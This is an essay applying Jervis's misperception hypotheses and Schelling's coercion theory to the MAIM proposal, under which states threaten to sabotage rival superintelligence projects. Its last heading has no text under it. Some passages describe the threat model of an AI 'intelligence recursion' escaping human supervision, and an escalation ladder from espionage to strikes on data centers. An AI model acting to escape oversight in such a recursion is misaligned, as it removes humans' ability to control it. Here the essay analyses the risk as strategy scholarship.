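# Why states assume rivals can see that their own threats are defensive

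## Threats, assurances and the security dilemma

A state's leaders know why they are arming, but their rivals must infer the reason from weapons, deployments and speeches that would look much the same whether the purpose were protection or conquest. In 1968 the American political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that actors who do not hide their intentions tend to assume others perceive those intentions accurately, a claim he listed as Hypothesis 12. If he was right, a government that means its threats defensively will often expect its rivals to react more calmly than they do.

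Suppose a government fears that a rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It prepares to sabotage the project by hacking the rival's data centers or, if that fails, bombing them. Its officials regard this as self-defense, because a rival with sole control of such a system might dominate everyone else. They expect the rival to see it the same way and respond with caution. But the rival can observe only a foreign power preparing, in peacetime, to wreck one of its most valuable industries.

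In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters any state from bidding for dominance through AI. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues called such threats "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression." In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a proposal by Jacob Stokes that the United States begin preparing for strikes on Chinese data centers. WinFuture covered the same proposal in German under the title *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal") (2026).

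### The promise inside a threat

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening a cost if it does. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military coercion, Schelling contrasted it with what he called compellence, a threat meant to make a rival do something. A state can deter by digging in or laying a minefield, then waiting in the hope that the rival never acts. Compellence requires the state to start an action that will stop only when the rival gives way, so the threat needs a deadline and a clear enough demand for the rival to know how much it must concede.

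Both kinds of threat include an assurance, the promise that a rival who complies will not be harmed. "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only if the intruder also believes the unspoken promise that stopping will prevent the shot. An intruder who expects to be shot either way gains nothing by stopping. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but leaves no choice to make.

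In that chapter Schelling also distinguished coercion, which works through the victim's decision, from brute force, which simply takes or destroys. Both can use the same means. American troops who raided Comanche villages were using coercion if they aimed to change the Comanches' behavior and brute force if they aimed to exterminate them. Schelling noted that the loss might have looked much the same to the Comanches in either case. A victim who cannot tell which is under way has little reason to comply.

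Schelling thought Western governments tended to forget the assurance that a rival who holds back will not be attacked, because a deterrent threat usually implies it. Each day that the rival holds back and nobody shoots confirms the assurance. If the rival does not believe it and expects an attack anyway, the threat gives the rival more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. By the same logic, a government that expected sabotage whatever it did would have reason to speed up its AI project.

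A further difficulty arises when the rival is already doing what the threat forbids. Schelling pointed out that a threat meant to stop overflights, a blockade or support for insurgents is partly compellence, because the rival has to change course. A state with no advanced AI project can comply with a ban by doing nothing, but one whose data centers are already running may have to slow down, shut down or admit inspectors. It also needs to know how much of that will satisfy the threatening state, and whether a second demand will follow.

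### Why a sincere assurance can fail to convince

Part of the reason is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. States have few ways to protect themselves that don't alarm other states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted their position with that of a householder, who can put bars on the windows or move to a safer neighborhood without alarming anyone except burglars.

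Jervis used the British navy as his example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany started building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British position was half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet could threaten Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel, whether or not Britain wanted that power, as the Germans knew well.

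Better information about motives would not have removed the danger entirely. Jervis (2001) argues in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that because no authority above states can enforce their agreements, even a government certain of a neighbor's good intentions today must allow for those intentions to change, and cannot guarantee its own future conduct either.

The dilemma is most poignant between security seekers, states that want to keep what they have and would not expand if they felt safe. Such a state may still start a war because it feels unsafe within its borders, and its neighbors may still need to deter it. For this reason, Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, preferred the label "not-greedy" to the usual "status quo power." He called states "greedy" when they want to expand for reasons other than safety.

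Sorting governments into these classes is hard, even afterwards. Jervis used the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 to show how the same decision can look defensive, then offensive, then defensive again. At first glance, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have sent them because he feared for Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later scholarship indicated that he also wanted to use them to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which makes the motive offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and prop up the East German regime, which makes the motive look defensive again. Historians had access to archives when they reached these views, while a government in a crisis must rely mostly on the other side's behavior. That behavior is hard to interpret because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of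 loss.

### Two accounts of how threats and wars are connected

Scholars have drawn two opposite lessons about threats from this uncertainty. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, associated each lesson with a world war but warned that neither war fits its model closely.

The deterrence model, inspired by the Second World War, holds that war comes when an aggressor doubts a defender's strength or resolve. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, describes two mistakes that lead to war. First, the defender makes concessions to satisfy the aggressor, who takes them for weakness and demands more. Then, when the defender finally stands firm, the aggressor dismisses the warning as another bluff, goes too far and sets off a war. The remedy in this model is to threaten early and not yield.

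According to the spiral model, which draws on the First World War, threats between states that fear each other provoke hostility and raise the risk of war, so conciliation is safer. The threatening state mistakenly expects its threat to improve the other side's behavior. When the other side becomes more frightened or angry and behaves worse, the threatening state concludes that its first threat was too mild and issues a stronger one. Each government sees the other's reaction as unprovoked malice, and two countries that could have settled their differences can end up fighting.

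When a government moves bombers within range of a rival, the effect depends on the rival's motives. If the rival is an aggressor testing for weakness, the bombers may stop it, and keeping them at home might have tempted it. If the rival has been arming out of fear, the bombers confirm that fear and it arms faster, which the government then takes as proof that it was right to send them. Nothing about the aircraft shows which case applies. Jervis therefore held that supporters of the deterrence and spiral models disagree less about theory than about what a particular rival wants.

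The models also differ on what the rival believes about the sender. Glaser lists among the deterrence model's premises that the rival understands that the sender has no greedy aims. The rival in this model is an aggressor that knows nobody is out to attack it and is testing what it can get away with. In the spiral model, the rival lacks that knowledge. So a strategist who recommends threats on the strength of the deterrence model has already assumed that the rival can see the sender's motive. Glaser cautions that deterrence theory as a whole does not include this assumption, since most of it barely addresses how a rival views the sender's motives. Someone can therefore defend deterrent threats without the assumption, but they then need another reason to think the rival will believe the assurance.

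Several cases fall outside this opposition. Glaser drew attention to states that are both greedy and insecure, which a purely firm or purely conciliatory policy could mishandle. The handout from MIT OpenCourseWare adds aggressors that do not know they are aggressors. Threats are safest against a state that knows it has large aims, because it is only probing to learn whether anyone has noticed. A state that sincerely believes it is the injured party may react to the same threat as a frightened state would.

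Mounting hostility is also weak evidence that the spiral model applies. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Misperceptions were common, but Jervis argued that the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan was willing to risk defeat rather than give up trying to dominate China, and the United States was willing to fight to stop it.

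Not every spiral requires a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera described one kind in which each government knows that its arms threaten the other, regrets it, and sees no other way to be safe. He called this tragedy and kept the name "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception, such as those that begin when leaders fail to notice that they are a threat. The difference matters in practice because better understanding could calm a conflict based on misperception but might do very little when the states' circumstances are the cause.

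Jervis recommended that governments unable to tell which kind of rival they face choose policies that would not fail disastrously if they guessed wrong. They should show firmness and a visible willingness to fight, but also offer promises and reassurance and pay attention to the other side's interests. He admitted that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to combine the two approaches.

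### Motive, condition and ability

Strategists who say that a rival will "understand" a threat may mean that it will understand the sender's *motive*, the threat's *condition*, or the sender's *ability* to carry it out. The motive is the reason for the threat, whether fear for the sender's own safety or a wish to gain an advantage. The condition sets out which actions will be punished and which will not, and it includes the assurance that a rival that complies will be spared. A rival can understand any one of these correctly and misread the others.

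A state's ability to carry out a threat is often the easiest part to show. German leaders before 1914 already knew that the British fleet could strangle their trade. Some of the conditions that would trigger a threat are also clear. Schelling thought nobody could misunderstand what the Western garrison in West Berlin was prepared to resist, because its position marked the line. If the same troops had pushed into East Berlin to make the other side give way, their position would not have shown where they meant to stop. Motive is the hardest of the three to show, because no deployment can reveal it.

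A threat can succeed even when the rival believes the sender is malicious. Families think badly of kidnappers but still pay ransom because they believe the money will bring the victim home. A government might likewise refrain from a forbidden AI project even if it saw the threat as purely aggressive, provided it believed that refraining would keep it safe.

But whether a rival believes that compliance will end the threat depends partly on what it thinks the sender's motive is. A rival that thinks the sender fears one dangerous project can expect the pressure to end when that project ends, while one that thinks the sender wants to keep it weak for good will expect compliance to bring a new demand. Schelling saw this problem in any threat that requires a retreat. A sender that demands a retreat of one mile can promise not to demand a second, but that promise is hard to prove in advance except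 through a long record of keeping such promises. Stronger proof that the sender can attack does not help here and can do harm, because it gives a rival that disbelieves the promise more to fear.

The distinction affects how much the advocates of MAIM have shown. Hendrycks and Khoja write that one should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. That is a reasonable assumption about the stakes. But an official in Beijing could agree about the stakes, know exactly which project would trigger an attack, have no doubt that the United States could destroy the data centers, and still conclude that Washington's purpose was to keep China from ever catching up.

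## Jervis's argument that states overrate how clearly their intentions show

If Hypothesis 12 is right, officials in Washington might never suspect that Beijing had misread their motive. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) lists it among fourteen hypotheses about how states misjudge one another. Several of the others help explain why governments assume their intentions are visible and what harm this does.

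Hypothesis 12 covers only intentions that actors "do not try to conceal." A government planning a conquest has reason to check whether its aim is still hidden, but one that arms for its own protection has no hidden aim to check. Jervis added that such actors rarely suspect that others may be reacting to a much less flattering picture of them than the one they think they are presenting. The hypothesis can still apply to sabotage, because a government would keep its methods secret but could be entirely open about why it wanted them.

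The idea predates Jervis, who quoted the British historian Herbert Butterfield in a footnote. Butterfield's *History and Human Relations* (1951) described a spiral of "Hobbesian fear," a reference to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a ruler would live in dread of one another. Butterfield asked his readers to imagine that they were terrified of another party but meant it no harm and wanted only guarantees of their own safety. They would feel their own fear vividly, but they could not feel the other party's fear or see why it should be nervous at all. They would also keep forgetting that the other party cannot see into their minds, and so "can never have the same assurance of your intentions that you have."

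Butterfield pointed out that nobody can inspect another government's motives, which would remain true even if every leader reasoned perfectly. He also described the mistake of forgetting this when predicting how the other side will react, which is the subject of Hypothesis 12.

In his article *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83), Jervis argued that leaders know other states' intentions are hard to work out, yet generally believe that their own are clear, especially when they have no wish to expand. He thought governments seldom tried to reconstruct how their rivals saw the world, although one would expect every government to have an office for this and every policy paper to include a section on how rivals would see each option. The British made the effort during the Second World War, with some success.

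In the same article, Jervis argued that states overrate how clearly others see their resolve, as well as their peaceful motives. Japanese leaders in 1941 knew that attacking Pearl Harbor meant war, but many of them expected the United States to fight a limited one and then accept Japanese control of East Asia. Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but doubted they would continue after Poland fell. According to Jervis, British and American leaders knew their own outlook so well that they thought it was obvious to everyone, so they did little to correct the German and Japanese expectations. A government that overrates how clearly its intentions show may therefore make its threats too weak as well as too alarming.

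### Why senders think their reasons are visible

States overrate how clearly their intentions show partly because they have information the receiver lacks and find it hard to imagine being without it. In Hypothesis 6, Jervis adds that the more time people spend drawing up a plan, the more they tend to think its message will be clear to whoever receives it. They can see the pattern in their own actions because they know what to look for, but someone who missed what Jervis called "the endless meetings" may see no pattern.

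Jervis illustrated this with the air war in the first eighteen months of the Second World War, when Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to limit the targets that their aircraft bombed. Drawing on work by the political scientist George Quester, he explained that each government knew which limits it was trying to keep and had its own reasons for any apparent exception, such as the German attack on Rotterdam. Each wrongly believed that its limits and reasons were just as plain to the enemy, but an enemy who did not know the reason for an exception could see only that bombers had hit a city.

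The two sides mainly misread the condition attached to the threat, not the motive behind it. But the case is not a clean test of Hypothesis 6, because Quester also found that neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither government realized what its raids were doing on the ground. Even an enemy who knew the intended limits would have seen bombs falling outside them.

Messages can be misread in this way even when the sender and receiver are not enemies. On November 27, 1941, officials in Washington warned General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. They meant an attack from outside, but Short thought they meant sabotage, his command's main worry. The officials did not realize how much the base was thinking about sabotage, and they wrongly believed that Short had seen the intercepted Japanese messages that made a surprise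 attack look possible. Jervis used this episode, taken from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, to support Hypothesis 5, which holds that misunderstanding is likely when the sender and receiver have different concerns and information in mind, and more likely when each assumes that the other shares its own.

In 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting the friendly British government to help by restraining the Japanese. British officials concluded instead that the United States needed the warning. According to Jervis, Roosevelt's effort made Britain less willing to join in opposing Japan.

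Better briefings might have helped in Hawaii and perhaps in London. They would help less where a government has a reason not to know how it looks, because understanding how a rival sees its policy may require it to consider a view of itself that it finds insulting. Jervis took his example from the historian Raymond Sontag's account of Anglo-German relations before the First World War. Each side could have understood the other's complaint only by admitting that it might have some merit. The British did not like to think of themselves as selfish or as blocking legitimate German expansion, and the Germans did not like to think of themselves as aggressive or as refusing to respect established British interests.

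A few people could see how their own country looked to others. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, wrote a memorandum that justified containing Germany on the grounds that it threatened British security. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the office's permanent staff, wrote a rebuttal suggesting that to a foreigner reading the British press, the empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe," with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without setting off a scream. Jervis noted that few other Englishmen could believe that anyone saw them this way.

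The dispute between Crowe and Sanderson also limits what the case can prove. Twenty years after his first essay, Jervis wrote that it was still uncertain whether British policy had rested on a correct view of German intentions. The British may have been unaware of how they looked to Berlin but still right about what Germany wanted. Hypothesis 12 requires only that they were unaware of how they looked, but the war can be blamed on misperception only if they were wrong about what Germany wanted.

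National pride may affect whole societies as well as officials. One explanation in MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on the spiral model is that schoolbooks and public speeches present a flattering version of the nation's past to build patriotism. People who grow up with that version do not know how their country has harmed others, so when foreigners voice fears based on those harms, the fears seem unfounded.

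### How a frightened rival comes to look hostile

A government that overrates how clearly its intentions show will often be surprised, but the more serious harm comes from how it explains the surprise. It assumes its rival knows there is nothing to fear. When the rival then does something defensive, such as dispersing its forces or guarding its factories, the government has already ruled out fear as the motive, so it concludes that the rival has aggressive plans.

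The second step, inferring the rival's motives from its behavior, is logical if the first is right. Officials can easily miss the error because they will find no flaw when they check this inference. The flaw is in the first step, an assumption about the rival's state of mind that may never have been written down.

Jervis later quoted an unusually open example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had any reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and said that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical warning that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On this reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of aggressive intent. Soviet leaders may in fact have been planning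 aggression, but Acheson's test could not have shown whether they objected for that reason or because they felt threatened.

Similar complaints about Western officials have continued long after the Cold War. Foreign Policy's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* criticizes well-educated Westerners, including some former diplomats, for not seeing that their good intentions in expanding NATO are not obvious to Russians. The criticism holds only if Russian fears are at least partly sincere, which many of those officials would dispute.

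The bias described in Jervis's Hypothesis 11 makes the second step more tempting. Governments tend to overestimate their own influence when another state does what they want, and to attribute its unwelcome actions to its own motives. As an example of the first tendency, Jervis cited American representatives in revolutionary Russia who protested several Bolshevik actions. When the Bolsheviks changed course, the Americans thought their protests were largely responsible, because they knew all about their own efforts and much less about whatever else had influenced the decision.

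Hypothesis 11 implies that if a state threatens a rival and the rival holds back, the state will conclude that the threat worked. If the rival arms instead, the state will conclude that the rival was hostile all along and that the threat was needed. Either way, the state has little reason to ask whether its threat provoked the rival.

Jervis (1976) developed the argument in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, where he described how the security dilemma leaves leaders with rigid images of their own and their opponents' intentions. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout outlining the models in the book's third chapter breaks one psychological explanation for spirals into parts. States underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. They believe that circumstances, especially the other side's behavior, forced them into whatever aggression they do admit. They then assume that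 the other side knows all this. They conclude that a rival that still objects must know it is in the wrong and be testing whether anyone will call its bluff. A government that believes this will expect the rival to back down under more pressure.

The error would, if repeated often enough, produce the pattern in Hypothesis 8, an overall tendency for decision-makers to see other states as more hostile than they are. Jervis gave several causes for this tendency: some officials regard suspicion as their job, many think it safer to treat a doubtful case as hostile, and people who do not feel threatening find it hard to believe that others see them as a threat.

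Jervis also did not think that governments should always try to correct this tendency. A leader has to weigh the likelihood and harm of an unnecessary arms race against those of trusting a state that turns out to be an enemy. If misplaced trust could be fatal, a government might reasonably prepare for hostility that it thinks unlikely. It would still do better to recognize that it is taking a precaution, because a government that treats its rival's hostility as established will see no need to reassure the rival.

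### An example with numbers

The following invented figures illustrate the two-step error. Suppose a government has threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project and thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is hostile. The rival then begins hardening (protecting its AI projects and data centers against sabotage or attack). Hostile rivals harden 90% of the time, peaceful rivals who are afraid 80%, and peaceful rivals who feel reassured only 10%.

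The more peaceful rivals feel reassured, the more strongly hardening suggests that a rival is hostile. Suppose the sender thinks its defensive purpose is plain, and so assumes that 95% of peaceful rivals feel reassured. Out of 10,000 rivals, 3,000 would be hostile, and 2,700 of those would harden. Of the 7,000 peaceful rivals, 6,650 would feel reassured and 350 would be afraid. Among them, 665 of the reassured rivals and 280 of the frightened ones would harden, or 945 in all. Hostile rivals would then make up 2,700 of the 3,645 that hardened, so the sender raises its estimate of hostility from 30% to about 74%.

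If the threat was harder to read than the sender thought, and only 40% of peaceful rivals felt reassured, the 2,800 reassured rivals would supply 280 cases of hardening and the 4,200 frightened ones would supply 3,360. Hostile rivals would account for 2,700 of the 6,340 total cases, so the estimated chance that a rival that hardens is hostile should rise only to about 43%. The sender who reached 74% started from the same prior belief, saw the same behavior and did the arithmetic correctly, and its only mistake was to overestimate how many peaceful rivals would see its threat as defensive.

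The gap widens if the rival takes a second protective step. The last column below assumes that the rival's aims and fears stay the same and that it chooses each step independently.

| Share of peaceful rivals assumed to feel reassured | Chance that a peaceful rival hardens | Estimate of hostility after one step | Estimate after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13.5% | 74% | 89% |
| 40% | 52% | 43% | 47% |
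| 0% | 80% | 33% | 35% |

A sender who knew that every peaceful rival was frightened would learn almost nothing from the hardening, since frightened and hostile rivals behave nearly alike. In practice, the difference could grow faster than it does in the table. A sender who has reached 74% may issue a stronger threat, which may frighten some peaceful rivals who had still felt safe. More peaceful rivals would then harden, so the sender would be relying more on hardening as a sign of hostility while it became less reliable.

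The error would matter less under other assumptions. If the sender had begun with a 70% belief that the rival was hostile, the estimates after one step would have been 94% and 80%, which might lead to the same policy. The error matters most to a government that is unsure whether its rival is hostile. It also matters less if peaceful states harden for ordinary reasons. Data centers need protection from thieves and spies even if no one has threatened to sabotage them. If reassured rivals hardened 60% of the time instead of 10%, the two estimates would be 39% and 35%, and it would hardly matter how the sender thought its threat had looked.

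In Hypothesis 14, Jervis argued that people tend to overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may fit other theories just as well. Before the German invasion of Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading toward the Norwegian coast. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would have begun on the same course. Jervis thought the British and the Norwegians should have been somewhat less confident until the two routes separated, though he did not call their guess foolish.

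Van Evera complained that the 1976 book never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and that research on the subject suffered as a result. The example above separates two of these elements: the sender's belief about whether the rival feels safe, and how differently safe and frightened rivals behave. A historian could show that the sender badly misjudged whether the rival felt safe and still find that the mistake made little difference, because safe and frightened rivals would have done much the same thing.

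### Cases, borrowed psychology and a warning

Jervis based his argument on diplomatic history and on psychological findings made for other purposes, neither of which tested Hypothesis 12 directly. In 1968 he supported the hypothesis with Butterfield's passage and the Anglo-German case, but cited no experiment on whether people overrate how visible their aims are. Psychologists later studied that question in the laboratory.

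The experiments Jervis cited concerned perception and judgment more generally. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the wrong colors, such as red spades. Their subjects took longer to identify these than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones at first. In research that Jervis cited in the later article, people gave ranges that they were 90% certain contained the right answer to a factual question, and most were right only 75% of the time. These results make it plausible that officials see what they expect to see and trust their own judgment too much. Applying them to a foreign ministry's beliefs about how Moscow or Beijing regards it requires several further assumptions. Jervis called the laboratory evidence for overconfidence solid and the evidence from case studies much weaker, though suggestive. He had also warned in 1968 that states are not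 individuals, and that psychological findings apply to organizations "only with great care."

The historical cases have a different weakness, because historians and political scientists study conflicts more than peaceful relations. As Jervis acknowledged, they therefore know little about whether states on good terms read each other accurately. He suspected that routine and outside constraints explain most harmonious relations better than accurate perception does. If so, misreadings may be about as common between friendly states as between enemies, and finding one before a war would not show that it helped to cause the war. The evidence for Hypothesis 8 is similarly loose. Jervis reported that there "seem to be" more cases of leaders wrongly fearing attack than of leaders being lulled by an aggressor, but he offered no count.

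Jervis thought a state's intentions might be impossible to determine even with all the records open. Misperception is harder still to establish when governments judge intentions in terms of probability. A government that put the chance of hostility at 74% has not necessarily erred if the rival proves peaceful, because that should happen about a quarter of the time when such estimates are sound.

Jervis warned scholars against too quickly calling a leader's wrong inference a "cognitive distortion." He compared the evidence in foreign policy to a ball seen with one eye. A golf ball close by, a baseball farther off and a basketball farther still can cast the same image on the retina, and nobody would call the viewer biased for guessing wrong. Leaders nearly always face evidence this ambiguous, and the other side may also be trying to deceive them. They have to discount some of the evidence to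 reach any conclusion, and they often do so consciously.

Being right does not prove that someone reasoned better. Winston Churchill judged Hitler correctly and Neville Chamberlain did not, but Jervis saw little difference in how they handled the evidence, since each fitted every new German action into what he already believed. A scholar who judged only their method would have to call either both men biased or neither of them.

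In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis also wrote that greater American conciliation might have eased the Cold War temporarily, but he believed Soviet leaders would still have tried to expand their influence as long as the United States remained capitalist and they saw opportunities. He did not treat the conflict as a misunderstanding. An American official who suspected Soviet hostility might therefore have been right, even while wrongly assuming that Moscow could see that American intentions were peaceful.

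To support Hypothesis 12, a historian must show more than that a government misjudged its rival. The historian needs evidence of what that government thought the rival believed about it, and separate evidence of what the rival did believe. Records of both kinds are rare, though some survive from the Korean War in 1950 and the war scare of 1983.

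## The case that a sabotage threat will be recognized as self-defense

A government can accept the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction without thinking well of its rivals, because the argument starts from what any state would fear if another were about to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues considered two outcomes. The state building the system might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Both outcomes threaten other states' survival, so those states would take little comfort from learning that the builder's engineers were competent.

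Hendrycks and Khoja later explained how a state might dominate its rivals if it alone had superhuman AI scientists. It could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even defeat the nuclear forces that now protect them from conquest. They thought the most likely route was an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A country that was a few months ahead when the recursion began could end up far ahead. Human supervision would be weakest during the recursion, so even the country's allies would have reason to worry.

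Hendrycks (2026) warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize total well-being, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. If he is right, officials in Beijing could trust the American government completely and still fear an American AI project.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that governments would feel so threatened, because AI might advance without any sudden jump, a rival could steal the leading model, and nuclear forces might survive whatever a superintelligence could do to them. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States at the time. A commenter who defended the strategy agreed that states would have less reason for sabotage if the gap were certain to stay small, but argued that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large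 gap in capability.

Hendrycks and Khoja also thought that sabotage would work. Developers of the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would be slow, and a country would fall behind its competitors in the meantime.

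Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from these premises that a state bidding for dominance must expect a rival to disable its project before it succeeds. They were optimistic that this expectation can hold states back without long treaty negotiations, provided states "collectively recognize their strategic situation." States have to recognize that a superintelligence in one state's hands would threaten the rest, and that the rest could and probably would sabotage that state's project. A government could recognize all of this even if it despised its rivals.

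### From spying to strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arranged the ways of stopping a rival's project into an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most violent. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks. If those failed, some leaders might consider physical strikes on data centers and, in dire circumstances, a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues thought strikes would probably be unnecessary, and in their answers to common questions they denied advocating an attack.

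Hendrycks and Khoja wanted a state to use the milder steps both to obstruct a rival and to show its own growing discomfort and willingness to go further. They also wanted it to tie the threat to especially risky work, above all a recursion, so that even a rival determined to build superintelligence would have a reason to choose safer methods.

In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it acts before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compared this with American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison explains the mechanism well, but it counts against the expectation that the target will recognize self-defense, since Iran's government has condemned American attacks as aggression.

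### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expected this standoff to arise by default but thought states would have to maintain it. Their model was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. They proposed similar understandings that states would not harden their data centers, because a state with a hardened project could pursue dominance without fearing sabotage, and even a rumor of hardening might frighten its rivals into acting early.

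They also wanted each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that all parties know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a Chinese data center. If Chinese officials don't know the attack's purpose, they may mistake it for the start of a war. If the two governments have already discussed which projects would provoke sabotage and what might follow, the officials can recognize the attack as limited and respond in proportion. The attacker also has to know that the officials understand this, or it may expect a violent reaction and hit harder at the start.

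Inspections would help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections, and that better information would spare data centers that only run consumer services from attack. They suggested that an AI system could examine a site and report only whether it complied, since human inspectors might learn trade secrets or see classified work. They acknowledged that this idea was speculative. They also recommended building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and keeping advanced chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats might not deter.

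Some critics accept that states would be tempted to sabotage one another but doubt that the result would be stable. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis wrote that the strategy frames the problem correctly but that its red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage, are unclear and hard to monitor. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states see too little of each other's AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expected deterrence to help, because fear of sabotage would give states a strong reason to admit inspectors, which they rarely do without one.

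Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation. The commenter who defended MAIM conceded that the paper could have been clearer, but said it was both: states can already cripple one another's AI projects and have reason to do so, and they should preserve that vulnerability as the technology changes. A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post in which Hendrycks presented the paper, complained that it framed what its authors wanted to happen as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

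Foreign officials would learn little about American aims from a forecast that every great power will sabotage projects that threaten it. But if Americans recommend that Washington prepare to do so, those officials will want to know what Washington hopes to gain.

### Coercion and self-defense

In March 2025, the month the strategy appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called sabotage threats "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the state bidding for total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that a state threatening to sabotage the bid is defending itself by trying to preserve some balance of power. They thought such a threat could be proportionate, since a state with complete power might no longer fear nuclear retaliation.

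A threat can be both coercive and defensive, as when a householder points a gun at an intruder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that Schelling counted deterrence itself as coercion. The threats in MAIM are also unilateral, at least until states agree on inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage "whenever a rival perceives" a project as an imminent threat, so the state that feels endangered decides for itself whether the danger is real.

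The reply is mainly about who is in the right. Hendrycks and Khoja could be correct about that and the target could still disagree. According to Hypothesis 12, governments tend to miss that possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja granted that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expected norms to change as security experts grasped the danger, and pointed out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. After that change, they wrote, states could easily justify sabotage at home and abroad.

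The nuclear precedent gives limited support to the prediction that other governments will see a saboteur's motive as defensive. Governments came to accept that a nuclear power would retaliate if attacked, but retaliation is much easier to present as self-defense than disabling a foreign company's computers in peacetime. Wildeford and Delaney noted that opinion would have to change a lot, since people now see training an AI model as normal and legitimate and launching missiles at a data center as completely unacceptable.

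Whether sabotage is called preemption or prevention also matters. Preemption usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack, while prevention usually means acting against a danger that is still developing. States find prevention much harder to defend, because the danger might never arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption," but the original paper's abstract uses the phrase "preventive sabotage." Stokes also described strikes on Chinese data centers as preventive, according to 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese news item whose headline dismisses the idea as wild talk from an anxious America. Which word fits would depend largely on how close a project was to a recursion, and the two governments might well disagree about that.

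Rehman and colleagues also doubted that a credible threat would deter, because a state that halted its AI development would lose about as much as one that suffered an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a threat could still steer a determined rival toward less risky methods. If the threat covers only a recursion, a state that complies keeps the rest of its AI industry, so it has a reason to comply. But it must believe that the threatening state will demand nothing more. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, later put more weight on such beliefs. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

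### What the rival does not need to believe

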